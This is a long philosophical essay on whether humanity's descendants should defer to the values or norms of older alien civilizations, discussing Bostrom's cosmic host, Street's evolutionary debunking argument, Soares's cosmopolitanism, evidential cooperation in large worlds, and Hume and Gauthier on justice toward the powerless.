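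This test is probably the best answer to premise 4, but it shows only whether the aliens anticipate our descendants' later opinions, not whether those opinions are true. A civilization with a serious moral blind spot could keep it throughout the test, and would give the highest marks to aliens who shared it. The test questions might also be easier than the ones that matter most, and aliens who wanted more galaxies could write their records to pass the test. Some philosophers would test moral advisers by how people's lives go after they take the advice. That works well if everyone agrees on what a good life is, but two species might not.

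Another explanation, offered in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that people are suspicious of moral deference because it usually means deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know than they are. That would leave room for deferring to someone who was clearly better placed. In earlier work, McGrath argued that on controversial moral questions we have no reason to think we are less likely to be wrong than the people who disagree with us. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* replies that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality now do have reason to think this about those issues. If people can sometimes know that they have the better view, they might also learn that they have the worse one. But if our descendants and the aliens were peers, disagreement would give both sides reason to be less confident, and neither would have special reason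 to defer to the other.

### Would older civilizations know better?

Bostrom gives a reason to defer that doesn't require testing anyone's conclusions. It applies only if moral truth is largely independent of what anyone wants or agrees to. He asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, would be better at finding moral truths than the average or most common member of the cosmic host. The host's members far surpass us in almost every other kind of knowledge, so we may have reason to mostly defer to their moral opinions, as far as we can guess them. Some of his other reasons for conforming to the norms of older civilizations would apply even if those civilizations had no special insight.

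The argument can be strong if many civilizations investigate the same truths independently. Suppose 101 civilizations consider a yes-or-no moral question, and each has a 60 percent chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time, and if each guesses at random, the majority will do no better than chance. If they share a bias because natural selection shaped them all in similar ways, the agreement of 101 civilizations may be little better evidence than the opinion of one. Bostrom's argument therefore requires civilizations to be better than chance at morality and reasonably independent, and nobody has evidence for either.

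The comparison with other fields of knowledge also applies mainly to present-day humans. Our descendants might know as much science as a neighbouring civilization by the time they met it at a border. Bostrom himself suggests preserving resources until we hear from the host directly or come closer to matching its knowledge. A technologically mature civilization might still give weight to the views of a thousand others, but it would have no general reason to prefer a single neighbour's views to its own.

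It is also hard to know what the host believes. Bostrom concedes that one might think we have access to its moral opinions only through our own moral thinking. But he thinks it can help to imagine how things look to observers with a different evolutionary origin, just as imagining a disinterested observer can help people in a dispute. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives an example. If other civilizations consist largely of advanced digital minds, they may judge humans by how we treat early digital minds. That guess seems reasonable, but it is weak evidence about moral truth, because such civilizations might want early digital minds treated well simply out of fellow feeling.

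Mulgan offers a more direct reason to expect advanced aliens to agree. Suppose astronomers discovered life that had arisen independently of life on Earth. Life would then probably be common, so its rarity could not explain why we see no alien civilizations. Either something always stops civilizations from spreading, or every civilization that could spread chooses not to. Unrelated species would be very unlikely to all make that choice unless they had a common reason. Mulgan suggests that any species that understands the universe well enough to build a lasting, visible civilization will also have discovered objective values, and that discovering them removes the desire to build one.

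The values would have to be ones that many humans reject. Total utilitarianism does not qualify, because its followers would fill the galaxy with happy beings and we would notice. Mulgan's candidates include the view that the universe should be left alone and contemplated, and the view that nothing is worth doing. If our descendants came to share such values, they would give up their galaxies, but nobody else would want to take them over.

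Mulgan calls his conclusions very speculative, and the case looks weak at present. Even if astronomers found a second origin of life, the grabby aliens model could explain the empty sky without assuming that any species agree.

A well-known argument also casts doubt on whether evolved creatures would find moral truths at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes a simple form of it, in which human morals are adaptations that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which has nothing to do with whether they are true. Sharon Street developed this into an argument against moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Realists have to say either that natural selection was connected with moral truth or that it wasn't. If it wasn't, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were anywhere near the truth. Street compares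 this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If it was, then grasping moral truths presumably helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But biology has a simpler explanation. Parents who valued their children's survival looked after them and so left more descendants, whether or not children's survival is objectively good.

Reflection may not remove the problem, because people can only judge some of their values by others, and selection shaped those too. Darwin thought that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A bee-like civilization could reflect on that duty for a million years and end up with a more consistent version of it.

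Enoch, a realist, answers that if survival is at least somewhat good, then creatures that evolved to value it will be right about something and can reason from there. That might give humans and aliens a common core of true beliefs, but the core would probably be small, and it would not show that either side had reasoned from it better.

Street's argument counts against alien moral knowledge as much as against ours, so it gives our descendants no reason to trust their own values more than alien ones. She concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. If she is right, nobody's values are closer to a truth that holds for everyone, and Bostrom's epistemic argument does not apply. Alien values could still be superior by our descendants' own standards.

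Even if moral truths can be discovered, skill in science may not help much in finding them. A false theory of gravity will make a civilization's spacecraft miss their targets, but a false theory of justice may never cause its plans to fail. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from his earlier work on AI, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. That is consistent with his argument about the cosmic host, because a very intelligent being could know what was right and not care. But then our descendants should defer to the aliens' moral beliefs, not their values, and watching what the aliens did with their galaxies might reveal only what they wanted.

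### Soares on whose standards to use

Soares holds that no utility function, meaning a ranking of all possible outcomes, is written into the universe for everyone to discover, and that it would make no difference if one were. If humans found a pile of sand on some planet that happened to spell out a utility function in Morse code, they would have no reason to adopt it, even as part of a compromise, unless human values already included obeying piles of sand. He argues that people who think present human values are flawed must mean flawed by a standard that human brains somehow point to.

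That standard need not favour humans. Soares calls his own values cosmopolitan because he cares about all sentient beings, including aliens with strange wants. He compares this to a citizen of one nation rejecting nationalism. Such values are found in humans but aren't only about humans. In one of his parables, people from Earth ask an ant queen's drones whether sentient life naturally respects other sentient life. The drones say no, and that such respect is peculiar to humans.

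Caring about aliens does not mean adopting their values. Soares would wish the ant-people well but keep all of his compassion for the Fuzzies, the young species they are about to wipe out. Averaging everyone's values would require him to give up some of that compassion to accommodate the ant-people, who have none.

Soares also expects cosmopolitan value to be complicated, so a random species would be unlikely to arrive at it. He is unsure whether aliens would be conscious, and puts the chance that many advanced species are sentient at between 25 and 33 percent, assuming his picture of consciousness isn't badly wrong. He still thinks humans might, on reflection, count unconscious aliens as a kind of kin and prefer a universe that contained them to an empty one.

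Soares would therefore probably accept the dilemma's conclusion that alien values could be superior only by standards humans already have in some form, and that humans who adopted them would be following those standards. But his pile of sand is an easy case, because sand falls into patterns for reasons unrelated to anything people care about. Aliens who had anticipated eighteen out of twenty of our descendants' own moral conclusions would be a harder case. Many people also seem to want to do what is right even if it differs from what they now think is right, and Soares hopes that humans will meet aliens who strain our idea of what is good. If this openness survives reflection, human values might themselves be a reason to defer to a source that had passed enough tests.

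### Judging in one's own case

The obvious objection to Soares is that he uses human values to judge whether human values are best. An ant philosopher could follow the same steps and conclude that ant values were best. If a hundred species each rank their own values first, and there is a truth about which values are best, at least ninety-nine of those species are wrong, so a species ranking its own values first is almost no evidence that they are best.

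Soares can reply that everyone has to judge by some standard, and that using one's own is different from favouring oneself. That is true, but his guess that a human region would be worth many times more than a random alien one does not follow from it. He is guessing about creatures nobody has met, his own species has a stake in the answer, and he admits that it is hard to be confident from a sample of one. A civilization with cosmopolitan values would have reason to discount such guesses when they favoured itself. Readers who agree with Bernard Williams that loyalty to one's own species needs no outside justification will find this less troubling.

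In human disputes, people deal with this problem by finding a neutral third party. A third species would bring values from its own history, so it might be no more neutral than the first two. In a 2022 paper, Bostrom suggests a different approach. He imagines one community whose norm is that everybody ought to favour only blue people, and another with the same norm for green people. If the two have little contact, each can say that the other uses "ought" in a different sense. If they interact a great deal, he thinks it is better to treat them as really disagreeing. On this view, the correct norm is whichever one would prevail if both sides were slightly better informed and more consistent. If neither would prevail, both are wrong.

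This keeps either side from simply declaring its own values superior. But it works best for communities in close contact, and civilizations that exchange messages across hundreds of millions of light-years may have too little in common for any values to prevail.

### Recognizing unfamiliar ends

Even a fair judge could fail to see what was good about an alien way of life. An ancient Roman would probably not recognize much of what people now enjoy. Soares expects to need a lot of explanation, and perhaps a very different mind, to appreciate some of the pleasures of the far future. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds might surpass humans in friendship, achievement and moral virtue, but find it unclear how we would understand radically superhuman flourishing.

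Human history suggests that people more often miss value in others than imagine it where there is none, at least when noticing it would be against their interests. Shulman and Bostrom warn anyone who wants to reserve privileges for humans to consider how people used similar positions to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Word choice can hide the same mistake. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether a world of locust-like beings would be as bleak as the word "locust" makes it sound, since they might cooperate, seek the truth and perhaps appreciate beauty. If "rich" and "complex" mean rich and complex in human ways, no alien civilization could do better than ours by that measure, and we would learn nothing from its failure to do so.

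Observers could also make the opposite mistake. Soares describes an AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which human-like figures dance endlessly and never say the same thing twice. No one is watching, and neither the puppets nor the AI feels anything. From a distance, this could look like a flourishing culture. He points out that people readily see faces in inanimate things and feelings in stick figures, so their sympathy is a poor guide to which aliens have experiences. Complexity is also a poor guide, since the shows are extremely complex even though nothing in them has experiences.

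Our descendants might try to learn what it is like to pursue alien ends. They could create minds with both human and alien sensibilities, let them live in both ways, and ask which they preferred. John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test for ranking pleasures, which was to ask people who had experienced both. But whoever designs the minds may also determine their answer. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard where someone has engineered it, and the same is true of a preference. A mind built to love alien music will love it whether or not the music is good. The results would be stronger evidence if many different designs gave the same answer, including some by designers who expected the other one.

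While that work went on, our descendants could leave a strange alien galaxy alone without knowing whether it held a great civilization or only the appearance of one. If they had ten billion galaxies of their own, they would be giving up only one part in ten billion. If they cleared it and later learned that it had held something valuable, they might be unable to bring it back.

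## Bostrom's case for conforming to the norms of older civilizations

Bostrom also gives reasons for deferring to older civilizations that would apply even if they knew no more about morality than we do. The 2024 draft in which Bostrom presents them is an outline, and its main argument has five steps:

1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. Its members may care about what happens in regions they do not control.
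3. They may support *cosmic norms*, which are shared rules of conduct for civilizations.
4. If so, we have both moral and self-interested reasons to follow those rules.
5. So anything powerful that we build or turn into should be a good cosmic citizen, one that respects the norms, cooperates widely and does not insist on getting its own way.

A good cosmic citizen could still use some of what it controlled for its own purposes, but the norms would determine how much. An Earth-descended civilization that accepted the argument might therefore have to give up galaxies that nobody could take from it.

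Steps 2 and 3 are only claims that something may be true. Someone 90 percent confident of step 1, 50 percent confident of step 2 given step 1, and 50 percent confident of step 3 given both would be 22.5 percent confident that cosmic norms exist. In his 2022 paper, Bostrom writes that cosmic cooperation would be worth some investment even if it had only a small chance of working. That seems right for gestures that take few resources, but giving up a large share of the reachable cosmos would need a stronger case.

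### Who the host might be

Bostrom thinks step 1 is probably true because it could be true in several ways. If space is flat or open, much the same everywhere, and does not loop back on itself, it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Some theories of inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe, imply that there are many other universes, and string theory may allow for them too. If we live in a computer simulation, whoever is running it would count as a host, and so would a god.

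The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is a harder case. It implies that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so advanced civilizations exist in many branches. Bostrom notes that those branches might have so little weight that they should hardly count. But the interpretation could make it more likely that we are simulated. Suppose a fair quantum coin toss decides whether anyone ever builds a machine that runs vast numbers of simulations. If only one outcome happens, the chance that we are simulated is about half, setting aside the self-indication assumption. If both happen in different branches, simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else, and we are probably among them.

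These possible hosts differ in their power over us. An infinite universe almost guarantees that advanced civilizations exist, but nearly all of them would be too far away to affect us. A simulator could do whatever it liked with our world, but the argument that we live in a simulation is much more controversial. So we have the strongest evidence for the hosts with the least power over us, which weakens any argument based on what a host might do in return.

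As for step 2, distant civilizations might care about our region out of benevolence or for strategic reasons. For example, civilization A may want us to behave in a certain way because it expects civilization B to work out how we behave and treat A's interests accordingly. Even a host that could control our region might prefer not to. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum that would guarantee it. They might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy and still hope the child will choose the farm.

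### Norms in layers

In a 2022 paper, Bostrom explains how norms could exist at such a large scale. A family has its own norms, but it belongs to a community, which belongs to humanity, and each of these has norms too. If civilizations also form a community, its norms would be the highest layer.

People can have reason to heed someone who can't affect them directly. Bostrom describes a worker whom only a junior manager can reward or punish. Because a senior manager can reward or punish the junior one, the worker should also keep track of what the senior manager wants. Civilizations could be in a similar position. By Ord's figures, a civilization now 25 billion light-years away can never reach Earth. But it could send signals to galaxies that our descendants might also reach, and so influence how other civilizations there treat them.

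Cosmic norms might be very different from ours and also be followed much more closely. Humans fall far short of their own standards, but the members of a host could have had superintelligence for a very long time, and Bostrom suggests that they may already have closed the gap between how they behave and how they think they should.

Bostrom lists several ways in which older civilizations could have arrived at common norms. They might meet. They might dislike disapproval, even from others who know only that some civilizations do a certain kind of thing, and not which ones. They might suspect that they live in someone else's simulation and behave accordingly. Sufficiently advanced societies might also converge on similar values. Bostrom also considers whether attempts to build AI with the right goals tend to fail in the same direction everywhere, which would produce many unconnected AIs with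 the same goals.

Groups can agree on a norm without agreeing on values. Two countries at war may both wish that someone strong enough would force them to stop. Civilizations with nothing else in common might support rules about borders for the same reason.

### Why anyone should comply

Besides the epistemic argument, Bostrom has three reasons for complying with cosmic norms, and they make different assumptions.

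The constitutive reason is that cosmic norms, or a somewhat idealized version of them, might be part of what morality is. An act would then be wrong because it broke those norms, much as a sentence is ungrammatical because of how speakers use the language. This argument requires a particular theory of morality and the claim that when humans call something wrong, they are referring to the highest layer of norms rather than to their own.

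That further claim raises a problem, because powerful parties have more say in forming norms, so a host could have adopted the norm that might makes right. Bostrom replies that norms protecting the weak often do arise, for instance because one elite faction needs popular support against another or because some influential people are altruists. He also suggests that our word "wrong" may be permanently tied to the norms we actually have, so that mistreating the weak would be wrong in our sense whatever anyone else had agreed to. But if our moral words are tied to human norms, cosmic norms do not determine what is wrong in our sense either. Tying those words to cosmic norms instead would again make what is wrong depend on what the powerful agreed to.

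The derivative reason is that, under ordinary morality, people should go along with others in some situations, such as those of the train passenger, the guest and the immigrant. This reason needs no special theory of morality, but it applies only if the civilization's situation is similar enough to one of these. An Earth-descended civilization that expanded into space that others had long governed would be quite like the immigrant. It would be less like one if it settled empty galaxies that no member of the host could ever reach. The other passengers on the train will feel the draught or miss the fresh air, whereas civilizations beyond our horizon will never notice any difference. Most people give some weight to other people's wishes about things that will never affect those people, such as a dead parent's wishes about a house, but they give such wishes less weight. The guest's situation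 fits best if we live in a simulation or a god created the world, because the world would then belong to someone else.

The prudential reason to comply is that the host might then treat us, or things we care about, better. This requires that its members can affect something our descendants value, and that they are disposed to do so based on how our descendants behave. A simulator could meet both conditions, as could an older civilization that our descendants will one day meet. Complying for this reason alone would be trade or a response to a threat, not deference, and a civilization would stop complying once it was sure that no reward or punishment was coming.

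### Cooperating with civilizations one never meets

Bostrom thinks that civilizations could influence one another even if they can never make contact. Our descendants may care what happens in a place they cannot reach. A civilization there could act in their favour if it predicted that they would act in its favour here, and our descendants could take that into account when deciding how to act.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) develops this idea most fully. It starts with a game adapted from one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter played with friends and colleagues. In this version, Hofstadter sends twenty people a letter asking them to reply "C" or "D" without consulting each other. Anyone who replies C gives $2 to each of the other nineteen, and anyone who replies D gets $5 for themselves. Whatever the others do, each person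 ends up $5 richer by choosing D. But everyone gets $38 if they all choose C, and only $5 if they all choose D. Hofstadter also tells them that he picked them because they think alike about problems of this kind, so someone who settles on C has reason to expect that most of the others will too.

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL, applies this reasoning to civilizations that cannot affect each other. In Oesterheld's example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left. They could reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or build a happy society full of art and science, worth 100 to people elsewhere with other values. Far away, someone who cares about art lives in a world with plenty of both art and suffering, so each can do more for the other's values than for their own.

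Here is a simple case with numbers. Giving costs a civilization 1, and receiving brings it 5. Our descendants think that a distant civilization will give with probability 0.4 if they themselves give, and 0.1 if they don't. If they give, they can expect 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1. If they don't, they can expect 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Giving raises the expected benefit by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and costs 1, so they come out ahead by 0.5. If *d* is the amount by which giving raises the probability, the net gain is

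5*d* − 1.

They break even when *d* is 0.2. If it is only 0.1, giving leaves them 0.5 worse off.

Neither civilization has to find out whether the other helped, and a civilization need not be helped by the same ones it helps. It can have reason to help civilizations that could never help it, because its choice is also evidence about how those that could help it will choose. ECL does require our descendants to care about what happens in places they will never see. If they cared only about resources they could use themselves, help given beyond their horizon would have no value to them.

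### How strong the correlation has to be

A distant alien civilization would not be a near-copy of ours, so a figure of 0.3 may be far too high. Oesterheld answers that a large universe makes up for weak correlations. Even if 99.99 percent of agents do not correlate with us at all on this question, many remain. If our giving makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to give, we can expect ten million more of them to do so.

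However, large numbers multiply the losses as well as the gains. Suppose that a billion distant civilizations share our descendants' values and another billion have different ones. Each can sacrifice 1 by its own standards to provide 5 by the standards of the other group. If our descendants' giving makes all of them 1 percentage point more likely to give, each group makes ten million extra gifts. By our descendants' standards, the gifts from the other group add 50 million and the gifts from like-minded civilizations subtract 10 million, which is a net gain. But if civilizations with different values become only 0.1 percentage points more likely to give, the gain falls to 5 million while the loss stays at 10 million, so the result is a net loss.

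In a very large universe, the case for conforming depends on how strongly our descendants' choice correlates with the choices of civilizations that have different values, compared with those that share our descendants' values. The absolute strength of the correlation hardly matters. If the benefit is five times the loss, the first correlation has to be more than a fifth as strong as the second.

Writers on ECL disagree about that ratio. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL* (2023), considers people who want to create as much good as possible and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. One argument for a high ratio is that the case for ECL looks almost the same whatever one's values are, so people with different values should respond to it similarly. An argument for a low ratio is that anyone's decision is better evidence about people who are especially like them, and sharing values may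 be an important part of being alike. Finnveden is very uncertain, but judges that his decisions provide at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. If the figure were 10 percent, the recipients of a gift would have to gain more than ten times what the giver gave up.

He would also be surprised if ECL recommended giving a random alien civilization's values more than half the weight of our own. At half weight, our descendants should give the aliens a galaxy only if it would do more than twice as much for the aliens' values as for their own, assuming the two are comparable. That would justify giving aliens galaxies they could use unusually well, but not dividing everything equally.

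DiGiovanni (2025) is more sceptical in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values, so ECL may give humans and early AIs no practical guidance, and probably gives none to advanced superintelligences either. If he is right about superintelligences, ECL would not affect how even a technologically mature civilization acts.

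No experiment or proof has settled the question, and researchers' interest in it is mixed. The Center on Long-Term Risk published much of the early work on ECL, but its *Overview* says ECL is not currently a research priority there. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* still tentatively recommends encouraging ECL.

### Whether such evidence should count

All of this assumes that evidence about what others will do is a reason to act, even when one's action has no effect on them. Causal decision theorists reject this, holding that a rational agent considers only what its action will bring about. In the example with numbers, *d* then counts as zero and giving is a loss of 1. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that it would be foolish for anyone else to cooperate with such an agent, since it would not cooperate in return.

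Philosophers often test decision theories on Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever is already inside, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second, but people who take only the second usually leave with much more money. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent favoured taking both boxes and about 20 percent favoured taking one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to favour taking both. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing than those for it. ECL does not depend on any single alternative. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists evidential decision theory, functional decision theory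 and some unusual versions of causal decision theory as supporting it.

A follower of causal decision theory might still arrive at something similar by committing itself in advance. If you knew that someone would copy you tonight and make you play Hofstadter's game against the copies tomorrow, you would have good causal reasons to commit now to choosing C. But this works only for copies that don't exist yet, and a distant civilization is not a copy of ours. It could work between settlements from Earth that will eventually lose contact with each other. *Anthropic decision theory* imagines a brand that makes its bearers cooperate with each other, and points out that a common ancestor would want all its descendants to have one. Earth could give its settlers the same commitment before they left, but it would not include aliens.

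Knowledge of what others will do is another problem for ECL. In one of Oesterheld's variations on the game, you are about to send your C when a postal worker who predicts people's replies almost perfectly tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen players will choose D. Your choice is no longer much evidence of theirs, so you may as well choose D. The other players hear similar predictions and reason in the same way, so the predictions come true. A civilization that learned a great deal about distant civilizations could be in this position, and might lose its reason to cooperate with them at about the same time as it learned how to.

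Oesterheld's solution is to follow the policy one would have chosen before learning anything. He illustrates this with another game, in which someone tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it comes up tails. If it comes up heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predict you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being the sort of person who pays is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. After tails, paying just costs you $100. A civilization that would still pay after tails could keep cooperating however much it knew. Many people find it hard to believe that paying after tails is rational, and nobody knows whether technologically mature civilizations would agree to pay.

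Even if ECL works, a civilization that gives because of it is hoping for a return. That makes ECL closer to trade than to deference, although the two could look the same from outside. Bostrom might not approve of this attitude. He writes that approaching the host with a hard maximizing mindset could be wrong, and that the host may care about how newcomers reach their decisions as well as what they decide. A civilization that gave only when 5*d* was greater than 1 might therefore do what the norms require but still violate them by how it made the decision.

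### Five assumptions about the host

The 2026 response to Bostrom that distinguished norms from domination also sets out five assumptions on which it thinks his argument rests, each depending on the ones before:

- Some version of rationality is a useful guide to how advanced aliens and superintelligences behave.
- At least some advanced civilizations can coordinate on a large scale.
- They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
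- Some of those preferences bind us morally, or give us self-interested reasons to comply.
- A superintelligence could discover what they are.

The response gives the variety of intelligence on Earth as a reason to doubt the first assumption. Octopuses are clever and dexterous but do not build telescopes, and simple rules of thumb often serve animals better than elaborate reasoning. So aliens might be very good at surviving without thinking about norms or agreements. Bostrom could answer that he needs only some civilizations to think about such things, and that an infinite universe would contain infinitely many that do. He also argues that the lack of convergence among human societies so far is weak evidence, because much larger changes in technology are still to come. Neither answer shows that such civilizations would be typical, which matters if the host's authority comes from representing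 most of the cosmos.

On coordination, the response describes three routes to common norms. Civilizations in contact could develop them by dealing with each other repeatedly. But messages would take so long that each pair might in effect deal with each other only once. If two neighbours each held a territory with a radius of 200 million light-years, near the small end of the range in the grabby aliens model, a question sent from the centre of one to the centre of the other would get no answer for more than 800 million years. By then, about one in six of the galaxies now within reach would be unreachable. Neighbouring groups of galaxies would have time for hundreds of exchanges during Ord's era of connection, so "only once" is too pessimistic. Still, civilizations would make most decisions about who settles what before the first few replies arrived.

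Neighbours would also struggle to check what happens deep inside each other's territory. The response concludes that norms based on contact may cover only what each side can observe at the border. If so, they might limit how far an Earth-descended civilization expands, but they could hardly govern what it does with the galaxies it already has.

A second possibility is that powerful civilizations influence others without governing them. On Earth, great powers have often found that this takes fewer resources than conquest. But the more unequal the parties, the more their arrangements look like coercion, and the less moral authority those arrangements have. The last route is correlation between similar minds, as in ECL. The response describes this route as the most speculative, because very different civilizations may follow different decision theories and be unable to model each other well.

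Bostrom leaves open how united the host is, from members in open conflict to members acting as one. He thinks a good citizen could help by supporting cooperation and lawfulness where members disagree. But a newcomer cannot conform to norms the host has not agreed on, so a badly divided host would give our descendants few norms to defer to other than keeping the peace.

### Silent and indifferent civilizations

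The third assumption, that advanced civilizations have preferences about the whole cosmos, may be the weakest. The response gives several reasons why they might not, or might never act on them. Stanisław Lem suggested in the 1960s that civilizations expand at first, run into limits such as too much information, and then merge into their surroundings. Some might hide because they expect any contact to end in war. Anders Sandberg and two colleagues proposed that others might sleep for billions of years until the universe cools and computing becomes more efficient. John Smart thinks advanced civilizations turn inward, towards ever smaller and denser forms, and would consider it wrong to send messages to younger civilizations because those civilizations might then develop less variety.

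These proposals would also explain why astronomers have found nobody, but none has direct evidence behind it, and none has to be true of every civilization. Even if most members of a species wanted to stay at home, a small group that wanted to leave could still settle many galaxies. Bostrom could easily reply that civilizations that do nothing outside their own borders are not part of the host as he defines it, and that enough others may remain.

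That reply raises a problem, because if the host consists only of civilizations that wanted influence and obtained it, its preferences may not represent what advanced civilizations want. The response similarly argues that if the host has little influence compared with all technologically mature civilizations together, its preferences have less claim to bind anyone morally. The prudential reason could survive, since an unrepresentative host might still be dangerous.

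Silent civilizations may also have strong preferences. If Smart were right, most of them would share a norm of leaving others alone, and our descendants could break it just by spreading. To follow it, they would have to leave a great deal of space for species that had not yet evolved. So evidence that the universe was full of silent civilizations would not clearly favour keeping more galaxies.

### If no host exists yet

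The response also covers the case where no agreement among civilizations has formed. Humans might be among the first to think about morality at all, and whatever norms they spread could become permanent. The response suggests that humans should then above all keep their options open and avoid irreversible damage.

Bostrom's draft supports two arguments that older civilizations exist even if ours is early. An infinite universe would already contain civilizations far older than ours, and in the grabby aliens model, expanding civilizations already hold much of the universe. Neither argument shows that those civilizations have agreed on anything, so there may be no norms to follow.

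His other answer is that the host might be a superintelligence that humans build in the future. He remarks that almost all of our lives may be taking place in the presence of one that we will later create. This makes step 1 more likely, but it doesn't support deferring to aliens, because our descendants would be conforming to the preferences of something that came from Earth, and they would have partly chosen those preferences.

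If the norms are still forming, our descendants might be able to influence them. In the 2022 paper, Bostrom suggests that anyone may contribute information or arguments, but that getting others to accommodate one's mere preferences would use up influence. A newcomer might get that influence from its own strength and resources, from an allowance given to every civilization under the norms, or as a gift from a generous older civilization. He expects our share to be quite modest. It would presumably be larger if we were early and held ten billion galaxies, but then the norms would also reflect our power more.

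### Norms that nobody can read

Suppose cosmic norms exist, but neither we nor our descendants can tell what they require. If our descendants thought the host equally likely to want distant galaxies settled and to want them left alone, the norms would give them no reason to do either. If they thought one of these preferences was 60 percent likely, they would have some reason to follow it, but there would be a 40 percent chance that doing so was the opposite of what the host wanted.

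Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence would be much better than we are at working out the norms, which is one reason he gives for why the host might want us to build one. One response is that even a superintelligence might not be able to learn whether a host exists by thought alone. It might need evidence, such as a signal from another civilization or signs that our world is a simulation. Without such evidence, it could probably describe many possible norms but not tell which of them anyone had adopted.

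Bostrom guesses that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, help civilizations cooperate, be modest and willing to learn, and secure resources that we later place under the control of cosmic norms. The response proposes a minimal list that includes accurate beliefs, some concern for every being whose welfare matters, priority to preventing extreme suffering, and caution about anything irreversible. Most of this advice is sensible whether or not a host exists, so following it would rarely change what our descendants do. Both lists resemble what thoughtful humans already recommend, perhaps because these ideas are universal, or perhaps only because humans wrote the lists.

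Two of Bostrom's suggestions would make a difference even if the norms stayed unknown. First, he suggests that the host probably cares less about exactly what a new superintelligence wants than about how cooperative it is. A civilization can be ready to bargain, keep its promises and stop when asked without knowing who will ask. Second, he suggests preserving resources until the host's wishes are clearer. Our descendants could settle distant galaxies before they passed out of reach and hold them in trust, using little of what was in them. Holding 1 percent of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's sphere would mean setting aside 200 million.

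Holding galaxies in trust could break a norm against settling them. Before any handover, a civilization that intended to give them up would look much like one that intended to keep them. Bostrom recognizes that leaving the decision to later generations works only if they are still inclined to follow cosmic norms. Some self-interested reasons to follow them depend on not knowing one's own position, much as people behind a "veil of ignorance" choose fair rules because they don't know which role they will have. Our descendants might find out that no one can reward or punish them, and then only moral motivation would make them give the galaxies up.

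## Whether a stronger civilization would give anything up

Philosophers disagree about whether the powerful have duties of justice to those who cannot resist them. In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought compassion would require us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us. In his view, they could have no rights or property against us, so they would keep what they had only as long as we let them.

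Hume argues that justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, exists only because it is useful. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would need rules about property. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them without asking who owns it. Justice applies between these extremes, when goods are scarce but not desperately so and people gain by respecting each other's claims. Someone who can take what they like without suffering for it gains nothing from such rules, so Hume thinks the rules do not apply to them.

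A civilization that had surrounded an inhabited planet would be close to Hume's case of rational creatures too weak to resist us. If it wanted the planet's star for energy, it could treat the inhabitants gently by moving them to a better planet and making sure nobody suffered on the way. To treat them justly, it would have to ask first and leave the star alone if they refused. Only a civilization that accepted a refusal would be deferring, and on Hume's view nothing obliges a civilization that strong to ask.

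Hume's own historical example suggests that gentle treatment isn't reliable either. He writes that Europeans' superiority over the people they called Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the two stood in the same relation as humans and animals. Europeans exaggerated the difference, then abandoned kindness as well as justice.

Hume expected justice to spread. It begins within families, extends to a society when families join together, and extends further when several societies find it useful to deal with each other. By that reasoning, our descendants would come to deal justly with any aliens who could help or harm them, but not with other aliens.

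### Morality as a bargain

David Gauthier built a full moral theory on a similar basis in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he starts with people who care only about their own ends and asks which rules they would accept because everyone does better under them. Each person could do even better by cheating while the others comply, but if everyone cheats, they all end up worse off than if they had all complied. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to become someone who keeps the rules with anyone else who keeps them.

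The content of the rules comes from an imagined bargain. Each party measures its concession as a fraction of the most it could have gained from an agreement, and the parties choose the outcome that makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. Gauthier adds a condition, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may bring to the bargain gains they made by worsening someone else's position. Without a condition like this, the result might be what the philosopher John Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage".

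Gauthier does not want to assume any morality in advance, so he needs a self-interested reason for the parties to accept the condition. He argues that people will not reliably keep an agreement they were forced into. That should persuade a strong party that needs the weaker one's willing cooperation, but it gives no reason to a civilization that could watch everything a weaker species did and overpower it at any time.

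Critics object that we owe certain duties to everyone, however little power they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gauthier's approach cannot explain this, because treating truly powerless people as equals brings no mutual advantage. Philip Cook's *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion* (2015) points out that such a theory might let us treat the excluded kindly, but not as free and equal. Hume made the same distinction between humanity and justice.

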